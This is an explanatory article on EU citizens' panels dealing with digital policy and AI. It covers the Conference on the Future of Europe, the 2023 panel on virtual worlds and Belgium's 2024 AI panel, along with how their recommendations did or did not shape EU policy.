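# EU citizens' panels on AI and digital policy

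## What are the EU's citizens' panels, and how did digital policy reach them?

A citizens' panel is a group of people chosen by lot who learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations to a public authority. Scholars call it a deliberative mini-public. Towns and cities have used the method for decades, and national governments more recently. The European Union first tried it on a large scale in 2021, in the Conference on the Future of Europe, a year-long event run by the European Parliament, the Council of the EU and the European Commission. The Commission held a panel on virtual worlds in 2023. In 2024 Belgium, which was then chairing the Council, held one on artificial intelligence with people living in Belgium.

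Panel members hold no office, and their recommendations are not binding. The weight their advice deserves depends partly on who took part, and the effect it can have depends a good deal on when the panel delivers it.

### Choosing people by lot

A random draw of 200 people from the whole EU would probably include nobody from Malta. It would also over-represent people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing politics. Organisers therefore combine random selection with quotas. They contact people at random, then fill a fixed number of places for each age group, sex, level of education and so on, so that the group resembles the population in those respects.

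The Conference on the Future of Europe's *Report on the Final Outcome* (2022) describes recruitment for its four panels. Polling institutes in all 27 member states recruited people, mostly by dialling random telephone numbers, to reflect the population in gender, age, nationality, urban or rural home, socio-economic background and education. The organisers deliberately over-represented young people, reserving a third of the places for those aged 16 to 24, and small countries, which received more places per head than large ones, as in the European Parliament. Each panel had at least one woman and one man from every member state.

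These choices made a person's chance of selection depend heavily on nationality and age. Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022) calculated the chances in *Study on the Citizens' Panels*, an evaluation that the consultancy Technopolis led for the Commission. A Maltese citizen had about 16 chances in a million of being selected, while a German, French, Italian or Spanish citizen had fewer than 1.5. Young people were roughly three times as likely to be selected as older people.

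A panel's votes are meant to show that people from many walks of life could agree on something after hearing evidence and each other. They do not estimate what Europeans think, as an opinion poll would, and the panellists, unlike members of a parliament, are not elected and cannot be voted out. The mix of people is also limited, because quotas correct only for the traits that organisers choose to measure, and two Maltese panellists can hardly represent Malta.

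### How EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, has a near-monopoly on proposing EU legislation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, can then amend a proposal, and for most laws both must approve the same text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months, a role called the Council presidency. The Commission also issues Communications, which set out policy but are not legally binding.

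A panel that meets before the Commission has written its proposal can influence the draft. If it meets while Parliament and the Council are negotiating, it has to compete with positions that parties and governments already hold. After the final vote, only how authorities apply the law remains open.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, went through all these stages in a little over three years. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, Parliament and Council struck a political deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. It sets duties according to the risk of each use:

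- It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring.
- High-risk uses, among them systems that screen job applicants, are legal, but providers must manage risks, keep documentation and make human oversight possible.
- Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry duties of transparency: people must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine.
- Most remaining uses carry few or no new duties.

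Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many different applications. The duties apply in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025 and ending with the duties for high-risk uses.

### The Conference on the Future of Europe

Leaders of the three institutions launched the Conference with a joint declaration in March 2021. Its four panels, of about 200 people each, together covered nearly all of EU policy. Panel 1 dealt with the economy, social justice, jobs, education, youth, culture, sport and "digital transformation".

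Each panel met for three weekends. On the first, in Strasbourg, members chose the issues they wanted to discuss, without a preset list. On the second, held online, they heard from experts and drafted "orientations", rough statements of a problem and a direction for solving it. On the third, they ranked the orientations and turned the best-supported ones into recommendations. Members did most of this work in subgroups of 12 to 14 people, with a facilitator and interpretation between four or five languages. The whole panel then voted on each recommendation, which needed at least 70% of the votes cast to pass. The four panels adopted 178 recommendations in total.

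The recommendations went next to the Conference plenary, which had 449 members. The panels had 80 seats, and the European Parliament and national parliaments had 108 seats each. The plenary also took in recommendations from six national panels and ideas from a public online platform, where people had posted more than 17,000 of them. Working groups, one per theme, did most of the drafting, and in April 2022 the plenary settled on 49 proposals, each with a list of measures.

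It decided by consensus, which required agreement at least among the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the national parliaments. The panels' members could argue and object but could not block a decision. If the citizens clearly disagreed, the rules required only that the final report record their disagreement.

### What happened to the digital recommendations

Panel 1 adopted 48 recommendations at its last session, at Dublin Castle in February 2022. Their full text is in the Conference on the Future of Europe's *European Citizens’ Panel 1*. About fifteen deal mainly with digital policy, including ten under the heading "An ethical and safe digital transformation". Three subgroups totalling some forty people drafted those ten before the panel voted.

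The panel wanted internet access to be a right, digital training for everyone, and essential services that people could still use in person. It recommended more money and staff for Europol's cybercrime centre, school lessons on disinformation, and tougher enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in any of the 48 recommendations. The closest is recommendation 46, which would require social media companies to flag how trustworthy information is, using machine-learning algorithms "kept in check by experts".

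The plenary grouped its digital measures under five proposals and noted where each one came from. Counting those notes shows roughly how many came from Panel 1.

| Plenary proposal | Measures | Citing Panel 1 | Citing only other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to digital infrastructure | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Digital literacy and skills | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Cybersecurity and disinformation | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Data protection | 8 | 8 | 0 |
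| Digital innovation | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 14 |

Nearly everything the plenary proposed on AI came from outside the panel's text. The plenary called for human oversight of decisions that involve AI in the workplace, transparency about the algorithms used there, and a requirement that employers consult workers before introducing technology that affects their conditions. The Conference on the Future of Europe credited these proposals to "WG debate", meaning discussion in the working group, and credited a call for safeguards against "discriminatory or biased algorithms" to both that debate and the online platform. Citizens also sat in the working group and one of them may have raised these points, but no panel of 200 had deliberated and voted on them as recommendations.

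The AI measures included an altered version of Recommendation 46. The plenary kept the idea of algorithms that highlight trustworthy information, but as an example of what platforms might do rather than the core of a legal duty. It replaced the experts' checks with a general principle that "human beings should remain in ultimate control of decision making processes". This principle covers far more than social media but is much vaguer about who would do what.

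The Commission proposed the AI Act five months before Panel 1 first met in September 2021. The proposal included human oversight for high-risk uses of AI, including hiring and managing workers, so on this point the Conference was endorsing something the Commission had already proposed.

Recommendation 43 is a clearer case of loss. Panel 1 wanted a new, independent EU-wide agency that would define intrusive behaviour such as spam, set up ways for people to opt out and withdraw their data, and find and punish fraudsters and companies that broke the rules. The panel proposed that the agency have EU funding, a council of university experts and professionals, and a rotating chair. Sanctions would include fines in proportion to turnover and limits on a company's operations. The panel's reason was that "there is no central agency with a strong mandate" to help citizens.

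The plenary kept most of the tasks but dropped the agency. Its data protection proposal includes a better definition of intrusive behaviour, European guidelines for opting out, action against fraudsters, and both sanctions. It leaves enforcement to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, and to national authorities, roughly the arrangement that the panel had found inadequate. The plenary also weakened Recommendation 44. The panel had wanted a mandatory certificate on every website to show compliance with the GDPR, but the plenary proposed only "encouraging" a certification system and added that it should not overburden small companies.

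The plenary could also propose ideas that a panel had not adopted. Panel 1 voted on but did not adopt a "Web ID" that would hold people's personal data and give websites only what a transaction needed. The plenary nevertheless proposed a common European digital identity, again based on the working group and the platform. The two schemes differ in design, so the plenary did not simply reverse the panel's decision. But its proposal fits the digital identity law that the Commission had put forward in June 2021 better than anything the panel adopted.

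Jones and colleagues found that the plenary had rejected none of the 178 recommendations outright, and that the final proposals cited each of them at least once. This is a weak test of success. Recommendation 43 passes it, with two measures on opting out and sanctions credited to it, even though its central idea disappeared. The evaluators themselves noted that some contested recommendations had lost much of their content in the process.

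### Who took part, and how good the discussion was

Recruitment fell short of the 800 places available, with 704 people attending the first session and 675 the last. Poland had the worst shortfall, with only a third of its intended participants on Panel 3. In most countries where the evaluators had figures, few of those contacted agreed to come, and in six countries the acceptance rate was 1% or lower. Recruiters signed people up immediately whenever a quota had room. Many citizens' assemblies instead build a large pool of volunteers first and draw the final group from it, which gives organisers more control over the mix of participants.

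With so many people refusing, those who accept are likely to be unusual. On Panel 4, 57% held a degree, against 28% of the EU population. There were no quotas for political attitudes, and the panellists appear to have been friendlier to the EU than other Europeans. Two thirds of those who answered a survey had a positive image of the EU, compared with 45% in Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion poll. Among panellists, 44% "totally" agreed that the EU should take more decisions, about twice the share in the population. Only 61% of panellists replied, and they did so after a weekend as guests in the European Parliament, which may have made their views more favourable. The gap is still wide, and it matters for the digital results because several of Panel 1's recommendations would give the EU more powers or new bodies, which a more sceptical group might have been slower to recommend.

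Participants liked the experience. After the final session, 95% agreed that they had felt respected in the discussion, and observers saw no significant case of a facilitator steering the content. The main problem was that the remit, which ran from pensions to 5G, was too broad for three weekends. Participants received no proper briefing on what the EU could do or was already doing, so some of their recommendations called for action already under way. Experts had to fill the gap in short presentations, and they seem to have had little influence on the drafting, since participants referred to what experts had told them in only three of the twelve subgroups that observers followed. In six of the twelve, a few outspoken people largely drove the recommendations.

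Digital policy may have suffered more than other subjects. Observers noticed that participants weighed arguments for and against more readily on topics like social security or a European army than on digitalisation, which seemed further from their own lives. This is probably the evaluation's most useful finding for anyone who hopes to put questions about AI to a panel, although it rests on a small sample of subgroups.

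The plenary went less smoothly. The panels' representatives had expected to be at its centre, but many of the politicians had not. Some politicians gave speeches on unrelated matters or left halfway through. At one session, all 80 representatives stood up in protest. In response, the organisers gave them more speaking time and better preparation, and the representatives reported that the dialogue improved.

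Jones and colleagues concluded that future panels should have a narrower question, more time for each topic, and better information at the start. They also wanted a clear account afterwards of what the institutions had done with the results.

### The Commission's promise

The Conference ended on 9 May 2022, and no one was obliged to carry out its proposals. The European Commission stated in a factsheet that the institutions would "examine swiftly how to follow up effectively", each within its own powers. In *The Conference on the Future of Europe*, a collection of expert views from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, di Carlo, Pornschlegel and Rayner (2022) advised decision-makers to treat the citizens' ideas on democracy as an extra tool and not as ready-made solutions. The plenary had gone further and proposed regular citizens' assemblies based on binding EU law.

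The Commission responded formally in a Communication in June 2022, promising that citizens' panels would in future deliberate and make recommendations ahead of certain key proposals. Each panel would now cover a single subject and advise before a draft existed, when advice has the best chance of being used. The Commission would choose which proposals were "key". The first of the new European Citizens' Panels, with about 150 members, met that December.

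## What did the panels on virtual worlds and on AI recommend?

The panel on virtual worlds was the second the Commission held after the Conference. It met over three weekends between February and April 2023 to discuss shared immersive digital spaces, often called the metaverse, which people typically enter with a headset. The Commission asked what "vision, principles, and actions" should guide "the development of desirable and fair ...". It planned to publish a Communication on the subject a few months later.

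### Who took part, and who briefed them

The European Commission's *European Citizens' Panel on Virtual Worlds* (2023), the panel's final report, gives an average acceptance rate of 4.46% among the people recruiters contacted. Recruiters worked much as they had for the Conference and again kept a third of the places for young people, here those aged 16 to 25, who make up about a tenth of the EU population.

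The panel was meant to have 150 members, but 139 people came to the first session, 135 to the second and 127 to the third, when the panel voted. By then Germany had 13 of its intended 19 members, and Luxembourg had none. People with no more than primary schooling were also disproportionately absent. Organisers wanted 32 of them, about a fifth of the planned panel, but had 22, which accounted for ten of the 23 empty seats.

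A steering committee of Commission officials and contractors ran the panel. One of the two Commission departments on it, DG Connect, was also responsible for the coming Communication. The committee chose five outside experts: three researchers, a consultant and an artist who works in virtual reality. They and a DG Connect official formed a "Knowledge Committee", which helped to write the information kit, answered members' questions and checked that the speakers represented the main positions. Contractors recruited and briefed the speakers with help from DG Connect and the Knowledge Committee, so the officials preparing the policy influenced what the panel heard about it.

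Petit and Oleart, two Brussels researchers, attended every session of both panels. In their critical study *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they report that Commission staff supplied more of the expert input than any other group. At the second session, a manager from the carmaker Renault spoke, and the organisers showed a three-minute company film celebrating its "industrial metaverse". Nobody offered a critical view of it.

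### From collages to votes

On the first weekend, in Brussels, members tried virtual reality at an exhibition and then made collages of the best and worst virtual worlds they could imagine for 2050. They sent questions to the experts, who answered alongside an improvisational theatre troupe.

The second weekend took place inside a virtual world, where members steered avatars around a digital venue. The event needed almost 100 interpreters for 24 languages, and staff had to coach each participant individually beforehand, according to Missions Publiques' *Here’s what happened when 150 citizens deliberated on and in the Metaverse*, an account by one of the consultancies that ran the panel. Members also chose their most important values that weekend, working from the European Declaration on Digital Rights and Principles, which the EU had adopted three months earlier. In the information kit, the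 European Commission's *European Citizens Panel virtual worlds*, organisers had already told members that the declaration "should help guide your work".

The third weekend was back in Brussels, where 12 working groups each turned the ideas on one topic into one or two recommendations and reviewed another group's drafts. Petit and Oleart recall that one participant still asked for a definition of the metaverse during the final drafting. According to the information kit, there was no agreed definition.

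### Eight values and 23 recommendations

The panel chose eight values: freedom of choice, sustainability, human-centred technology, health, education, safety and security, transparency, and inclusion. Five of these closely match headings in the EU's declaration. The panel gave more prominence to the other three, health, education and transparency, which have no headings of their own there. It took freedom of choice to mean that people should be able to stay out of virtual worlds without being disadvantaged.

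On the last day, members scored each recommendation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) on anonymous paper ballots. The table groups the 23 recommendations by purpose.

| Subject | What the panel wanted | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Work, training and information | Labour rules for virtual work, training for workers and teachers, free public information, a guide to good behaviour | 5.0–5.5 |
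| Data and identity | Clear consent to data use, a law on personal data, rules on anonymity | 5.0–5.4 |
| Health | A research programme, indicators of health and social effects | 5.0–5.3 |
| Access and protection | Internet for everyone, equal access, legal protection for vulnerable people | 4.9–5.3 |
| Certificates | Certificates for companies and users, simple labels for applications | 4.8–5.2 |
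| Funding, standards and EU leadership | EU co-financing, regular review of guidelines, joint forums, a pioneering role for the EU | 4.8–5.0 |
| Environment | Repairable equipment, penalties and rewards for energy use | 4.8 |
| Policing | An international police for virtual worlds, AI to support it | 4.1–4.8 |

Teacher training ranked highest, at 5.5. The panel wanted compulsory refresher courses on online safety, ethics and digital tools, leading to an EU certificate. Rules on anonymity followed at 5.4. Members thought people should be able to remain anonymous for entertainment, leisure or research, but should have to prove who they are to transfer money, use government services or buy age-restricted goods. They said they found it hard to picture how this would work, and asked the EU to begin with research.

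Other proposals were more concrete. One group imagined coloured doors at the entrance to each virtual platform, with a red door to warn users that the company might share a lot of sensitive data. Another set 2031 as the deadline for internet access everywhere. Members also wanted companies that run data centres to offset their energy use under a scheme similar to the EU's carbon market.

The panel often preferred cooperation with industry, but it was readier to regulate than Petit and Oleart's count implies. They found only one recommendation that mentions binding legislation and one that mentions penalties for companies, which is too low. The group that proposed the coloured doors wanted "new regulations" to make them mandatory, the data protection group asked for an EU legal act, and the anonymity group wanted sanctions for service providers that broke the rules.

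The panel's priorities are hard to infer from the votes, because every recommendation except the one on AI and policing scored between 4.8 and 5.5. The Commission published only averages, so a score of 4.8 could mean mild approval from everyone or strong approval from most members and strong objections from a few. Unlike the Conference's 70% threshold, the vote did not eliminate any recommendations. The final report gives no justification for seven of the recommendations.

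### AI for the police

Recommendation 9, the only one devoted to AI, scored lowest, at 4.1. It built on Recommendation 8, in which the panel proposed an international police force for virtual worlds. Officers would deal with ordinary crimes, hatred and bullying. In cases of hatred or bullying, they would first help offenders learn from their mistakes and could eventually expel them. They would also advise people who seemed to be harming themselves, for instance through addiction.

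In Recommendation 9 the panel wanted AI to help these officers prevent and fight crime and to assist in "controlling what is happening in virtual worlds". It attached several conditions:

- AI would assist the police without replacing them.
- The system would have public funding, public owners and public managers. The authorities could hire private companies for their expertise, but could not put them in charge.
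- An independent European public body, "such as a constitutional court", would define and enforce the ethical principles.
- Those principles would come from a democratic process, last a long time and stay out of reach of any party or person in power.

Members wrote that they wanted to avoid creating a "big brother" and to stop AI from influencing behaviour. Public ownership would address their distrust of companies, but it offers no protection against a government that wants to watch its citizens. Members relied on the independent body and its constitution-like principles for that protection.

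The panel did not settle what the system would be allowed to observe, which is the most difficult part. A police AI that monitors virtual worlds in general would have to watch people at leisure, where the panel wanted them to be anonymous. Perhaps software could monitor behaviour without identifying anyone until a crime occurred, but the panel did not work this out. The final report does not explain the low score. Since the police force without AI scored 4.8, members probably had more doubts about the AI than about the policing. The police AI's score of 4.1 is still above the middle of the scale, so the panel as a whole leaned towards accepting it.

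### The Belgian panel on AI

A year later, Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, convened 60 people to discuss AI. They met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024, after Parliament and Council had already reached a deal on the AI Act. The organisers hoped the results would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029 and Belgium's own positions.

*A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union, describes a two-stage selection. Organisers sent letters to 16,200 people drawn at random from a commercial database, and 1,170 of them, or 7.22%, volunteered. (The ministry's web article gives 1,070, but the percentage matches the higher number.) The organisers then drew 60 of these volunteers, balancing language, region, age, sex, socio-economic situation and family origin.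 They had sent half the letters to people in less favourable circumstances because such people volunteer less often. Even so, 28 of the 60 had been through higher education, slightly more than planned, and only two had no more than primary schooling.

As in the Commission's panels, organisers aimed to give a third of the places to young people. Belgians could vote in European elections from the age of 16 for the first time that year, and three members were under 18, according to the news site Democracy Technologies. Each participant received €320 at the end, and organisers provided childcare, as well as hotel rooms for those who lived far away. All 60 turned up and only three dropped out. This was a better record than the virtual worlds panel's, though the Belgians had much shorter journeys.

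The organisers asked the panel how it saw the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities the technology brought for society, and what European institutions and companies should focus on over the next five years. They wanted broad "visions" rather than recommendations about what the EU should do, because they feared that technical proposals would soon be out of date.

The organisers also kept explanations of how AI works out of the discussions, because they saw citizens' expertise as "social and human, not technological". Members first tried out 15 AI applications, and experts then responded to the points they raised. This let members set the agenda, but Petit and Oleart found that early discussions lacked a shared understanding of the subject. The panel later said that people need to know where an AI system's data comes from and how developers train the system, which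 is much of what the organisers had left out.

### Nine messages

The panel adopted nine "key messages", each with observations, a vision and often a list of "avenues to explore". Five of them covered these subjects:

- **Work:** AI should help people without replacing them. The panel wanted employers to use the time saved to improve jobs, and suggested a "robot tax" to help pay for training. Members also worried that governments would take easier work as a reason to raise the retirement age.
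- **Learning:** Schools should teach pupils to question what AI produces while preserving basic skills such as writing on paper. Artists should receive payment when AI systems draw on their work.
- **Research:** Europe should spend more on AI research and make it attractive for researchers to stay. Doctors could learn from pooled, anonymised health data, but companies should have no access to it.
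- **Europe's position:** The EU should invest more in AI, be able to inspect the data used to train models, and force companies to withdraw systems that break its rules. The panel also wanted a European search engine and social network.
- **Global agreements:** The EU should lead talks on ethics, climate and social justice. Willing countries could start without the others, as they had with the treaty on landmines.

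The panel disagreed with the AI Act on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Members were surprised to learn that the Act treats deepfakes as low risk, and they wanted it to class both deepfakes and AI-generated fake news as high risk. They feared damage to elections and reputations, fake nude pictures, and a general loss of trust in which people doubt reliable information too. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024), an outside observer's account of the launch in May, notes some debate there about whether the Act already covers certain political deepfakes adequately.

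Changing the category might not achieve what members wanted, because the duties for high-risk uses fall mainly on providers, while many of the harms come from malicious users. Several of the panel's other ideas were aimed more directly at those users. It wanted prompt penalties for making or spreading illegal deepfakes, a complaints procedure that ordinary people could use, and a duty on media and political parties to disclose their use of AI.

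The message on the economy was the most ambitious and the least developed. Members objected that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, decide how AI develops. They argued that Europe pays for foreign algorithms and loses income when AI takes over people's work, while the profits go abroad. They proposed helping several European companies grow, because they thought a single European champion would be another monopoly and a foreign buyer could acquire all its knowledge at once.

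To replace lost revenue without holding back business, the panel proposed taxing only the profits that come from using AI. It did not say how a tax office would separate these from a company's other profits, a task that would become harder as AI spread through ordinary business. The panel also thought a universal basic income was worth exploring. Members acknowledged that they did not have "a fully developed vision" and asked for a separate citizens' panel on the subject.

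On the environment, members thought that climate targets completely overlooked AI's use of energy, water and materials. They suggested an EU regulation under which authorities would assess each use of AI against criteria including its value to society. Suppliers of "useless applications" would face financial penalties, while developers who reduced their climate impact could earn rewards. Healthcare systems that save lives could justify a larger footprint. The panel also wanted an eco-label. Its evidence was thin, as the only consumption figure members cited was for online video, not AI.

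In its last message, the panel called for a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part in decisions made with AI. It wanted people involved throughout, not just to approve the result, especially in high-risk cases such as medical diagnosis and loans. The panel said AI should not prescribe medicines on its own, though some members thought it could make diagnoses more objective.

The panel insisted that humans must remain responsible in war, but said it could accept a machine's decision if people had intervened at the input stage and controlled the data. FPS Foreign Affairs put this more firmly in its summary, writing that AI should never decide alone. Members may not have explored the question very far, since Davies heard one say at the launch that they had chosen not to dig into defence "because as citizens we are against war".

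The panel approved all nine messages almost unanimously. Some members felt they knew too little about economics to say anything useful. On the environment, one member thought that making the polluter pay would mainly punish research, and another asked why AI should be singled out. One man agreed with the text on human oversight but abstained because he had had little chance to join the debate.

### Did the panel change its members' minds about AI?

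The Belgian organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Answers ran from 1 (complete disagreement or no trust) to 5 (complete agreement or trust).

| Question, in brief | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |
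| I trust the Belgian federal government | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| This panel's results could inspire European decisions on AI | 3.7 | 4.2 |

Members became much more trusting of AI and more confident in citizens' panels, while their trust in governments hardly changed. The figures do not support the organisers' conclusion that they "clearly confirm the transformative nature of citizen panels", because there was no comparison group and the published results include neither the number of people who answered nor a test of statistical significance. The organisers did acknowledge that the figures apply only to this panel.

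Even if the increase in trust was real, it may have been a response to what members were shown rather than to deliberation. Members had seen 15 demonstrations of AI and, according to Petit and Oleart, heard mostly positive accounts of its potential. The same observers say that the organisers were concerned about how critical members were in the early sessions, and changed the line-up of experts for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

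The answers on employment are especially hard to interpret. The average fell to 1.5, so members almost rejected the idea that AI threatens jobs. Yet that same weekend they approved a text warning of rising unemployment and a "threat to many professions". Perhaps they believed good policy could prevent these losses, but the questionnaire had no question about this.

### What the panels were free to question

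Both sets of questions assumed that the technology would be developed. Petit and Oleart point out that the virtual worlds panel had to consider how to make virtual worlds "desirable and fair", not whether Europe should invest in them. The Belgian panel likewise had to discuss AI's "further evolution". Members could still object to the technology altogether under either wording, but the questions gave the panels no reason to spend time on such objections.

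The virtual worlds panel had a narrow subject but could propose specific actions, and its members filled in a template with questions about who should carry them out and how. The Commission had told them that their work would feed into a non-legislative initiative, so any new laws they asked for would have to come later. The Belgian panel on AI could cover subjects from school homework to the tax system and war, but it had less room to prescribe action. When it called for moving deepfakes to a higher risk class, it was asking to reopen a law that the EU had only just settled.

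Neither panel's mandate covered whether these technologies should be used at all, but members of both came close to that question. The virtual worlds panel defended people's right to stay out of virtual worlds. The Belgian panel went further with its environmental test, under which some uses of AI would have to be justified.

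## Did the two panels change EU policy?

A panel changed policy only if it led officials to do something they would not otherwise have done. A recommendation can match a policy because officials already wanted the same thing, and officials can easily cite a recommendation whether or not it influenced them. Influence is hard to establish from outside because institutions rarely publish their drafts, but the order of events can help. A plan that existed before the panel met cannot have come from the panel. If a distinctive idea appears first in the recommendations and then in the policy, the panel may well have been its source.

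### The strategy on virtual worlds

The Commission adopted its strategy on virtual worlds and "Web 4.0" on 11 July 2023, eleven weeks after the panel's last session. Web 4.0 is the Commission's name for an expected next stage of the internet in which digital and physical surroundings merge.

Judged by citation alone, the panel did very well. In *An EU initiative on Web 4.0 and virtual worlds* (2023), the Communication that sets out the strategy, the European Commission called the panel's voices "particularly relevant" and credited it on several specific points. The Commission also published all 23 recommendations alongside the Communication, as an official document. The German campaign group Mehr Demokratie, in *Virtual worlds for everyone*, called the strategy "largely inspired" by the recommendations.

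But the Commission had decided to have a strategy before it convened the panel, so the panel could influence only the strategy's contents. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2023), which contains the recommendations, officials had already announced the initiative in their 2023 work programme. They had also launched an industry coalition on virtual and augmented reality in September 2022. Petit and Oleart write that its workshops, mainly with companies and academics, began in 2021.

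In the panel's final report, the European Commission listed five recommendations that the Communication's actions "address" and a sixth that it was handling through a separate proposal on digital identity.

| Recommendation | What the panel wanted | What the Commission put forward | What existed before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Funding | EU co-financing for sustainable, user-centred virtual worlds | Money from several EU funds, and a possible partnership with industry | Most of the funds |
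| 5. Forums | Regular meetings of companies, researchers, officials and users | An expert group of member states and a technical forum on governance | The industry coalition |
| 10. Teachers | Training, with compulsory refresher courses and an EU certificate | Online material for young people, parents and educators | An EU strategy for children online |
| 14. Health | A large research programme in which companies would have to take part | EU-funded research on health, including children's health | The EU's general research fund |
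| 19. Identity | Rules on when people must prove who they are and when they can stay anonymous | A digital identity law | The proposal itself, from June 2021 |
| 23. Leadership | The EU as a pioneer in regulating virtual worlds | A strategy to make the EU a major player | A call from national leaders in March 2023 |

Teacher training was the panel's favourite recommendation. The Commission's claim to have addressed it is the least convincing, because none of the Communication's ten actions would provide teacher training. Schools are mainly a national responsibility, and the Commission noted that its response depended on the EU's powers and resources. But the panel had asked the EU to issue guidelines to member states and supply the training programmes, which would have been easier than running the courses.

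The panel and the European Commission used similar wording about EU leadership but had different aims. The panel wanted the EU to lead in "controlling, overseeing and regulating" virtual worlds, whereas the Commission wanted it to become "a major player in nascent markets" while upholding EU values. National leaders had called for the EU to stay at the forefront of Web 4.0 a month before the panel voted, so officials had little need for citizens to suggest leadership as a goal.

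The panel is more likely to have influenced the research on health. The Commission linked this research directly to the panel's principle that health should be fundamental to virtual worlds, and promised to study the effects on children in particular. But it left out the panel's demand that companies bringing the technology to market take part in the research.

The Commission credited the panel with some ideas that are hard to trace to anything the panel wrote. Officials said that the panel and other consultations had "strongly emphasised" the need for open and interoperable virtual worlds, meaning that users could move between platforms with their avatars and belongings. Interoperability does not appear in the panel's 23 recommendations or eight values. The Commission also wrote that the panel had shown "user acceptance" to be crucial. The recommendations mention acceptance once, in an argument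 that training would help workers accept virtual worlds. Members may have discussed both subjects at length without writing them down. But the first value on the panel's list was the freedom to stay out of virtual worlds, so it is odd to cite the panel in support of getting people to accept them.

Several recommendations called for new or revised law on labour standards, consent to data use, repairable equipment, energy use, personal data, anonymity and the protection of vulnerable people. As the Commission had warned members from the start, none of the ten actions was a proposal for legislation. Its main answer was that existing and proposed laws already dealt with many of the problems. This was reasonable for personal data, because the General Data Protection Regulation applies in virtual worlds too and the panel had asked for a new act only if existing law left a gap. The answer on the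 environment was much weaker. The Commission acknowledged that headsets, data centres and networks would use more energy, then pointed to the savings that virtual models could bring to industry. It did not propose the repair rules or energy charges that the panel wanted.

### What the Commission delivered

In the Communication, the European Commission promised a "Virtual Worlds Toolbox" for the general public "in response to" the panel. It planned to release the toolbox in early 2024 but did so on 31 March 2025. The Commission's *Commission launches ‘Virtual Worlds Toolbox' to help citizens explore new digital spaces* (2025) describes the toolbox as an online guide to working, learning and playing in virtual worlds, with advice on legal rights, cybersecurity and disinformation.

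The panel had wanted a central information platform and a guide to good behaviour, and the toolbox comes close to both. It is probably the clearest case of a citizens' idea becoming something people can use. Even here the match is loose, because the Commission had planned to cover copyright and the management of virtual assets in the toolbox, which the panel had not raised. Comparing the Commission's drafts from before and after April 2023 would show whether officials already had such a guide in mind.

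In early 2025, officials also matched newer projects to individual recommendations. The European Commission's *Laying the Groundwork for Concrete Action* includes these:

- three EU-funded projects on digital skills, for the recommendation on training workers;
- an observatory at Europol, the EU's police agency, to track risks and opportunities for law enforcement, for the recommendation on a virtual police force;
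- a project developing a code of conduct for immersive technology, for the recommendation on coloured doors, among others;
- an international conference on governance, held with the Polish Council presidency, for the recommendation on forums.

Most of these are only loosely related to what the panel proposed. There is an observatory instead of patrols, and a code of conduct instead of the mandatory warning system that the panel wanted the EU to impose on companies. The health research, which the Commission had scheduled for late 2023, was still among the "upcoming initiatives".

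Together, this list and the one in the final report link 11 of the 23 recommendations to some action. The toolbox resembles two more, which brings the total to 13. Only two of the seven recommendations that called for law appear on either list: the coloured doors, which led to a code of conduct, and digital identity, where the proposal predated the panel by two years. The European Commission did say it could look further at new kinds of data, such as biometric data, which identifies people by their bodies.

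The largest commitment came in December 2025, when the Commission launched a partnership with the Virtual Worlds Association. The European Commission (2025) plans to invest up to €200 million in research and innovation, and the association's members are to contribute at least as much by 2030. Siemens leads the association, whose 18 founding members are companies, universities, research organisations and a public broadcaster. None is a trade union or consumer group. In the announcement, officials again wrote that the panel's recommendations guide the strategy. The panel did ask for EU co-financing and for close work between companies, researchers and the EU. But it also wanted users to be involved, and its funding recommendation scored 4.8, which was among the lower scores.

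The policy was still active in late 2026. Researchers, developers and industry representatives met at the partnership's annual forum in Valencia on 2 and 3 November to discuss research priorities, with a focus on AI, according to *Where AI meets virtual worlds* (2026), an account by IRIS-XR, one of the participating projects. Member states must also offer their citizens digital wallets for proving their identity by the end of the year, as the European Commission (2026) reminded the European Parliament in July. The panel also wanted clear rules on when nobody may ask people for proof of identity.

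### The Belgian panel and the AI Act

The Belgian panel had almost no chance of changing the AI Act. Negotiators had reached a deal in December 2023, eleven weeks before the panel first met. Parliament approved the text in March 2024, before the panel's second weekend, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May. IEU Monitoring (2024), an EU news service, carried the announcement of the panel's report the next day.

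The organisers had aimed instead at the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, a short statement of priorities by national leaders. The timing was again tight, because leaders had begun discussing the agenda the previous autumn and adopted it on 27 June, five weeks after the panel's report came out. The agenda also had little room for nine messages on AI, since it covers subjects from defence to farming.

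Petit and Oleart recount that a foreign ministry representative guaranteed members at the last session that their work would reach the political level, and FPS Foreign Affairs wrote that it would "inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government and inform their policies". Promising to pass a report to politicians is easy, because it commits them to nothing. The Commission at least told the virtual worlds panel which recommendations it thought it had addressed, so that others could check.

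The Act kept the approach to deepfakes that had surprised the panel. It requires disclosure that content is artificial, with some exceptions, but does not treat deepfakes as high risk in themselves. If the EU tightens these rules, that alone would not show the panel's influence, because many campaigners, politicians and victims also want tighter rules. Stronger evidence would be lawmakers citing the panel or adopting one of its more specific ideas, such as requiring political parties to disclose their use of AI.

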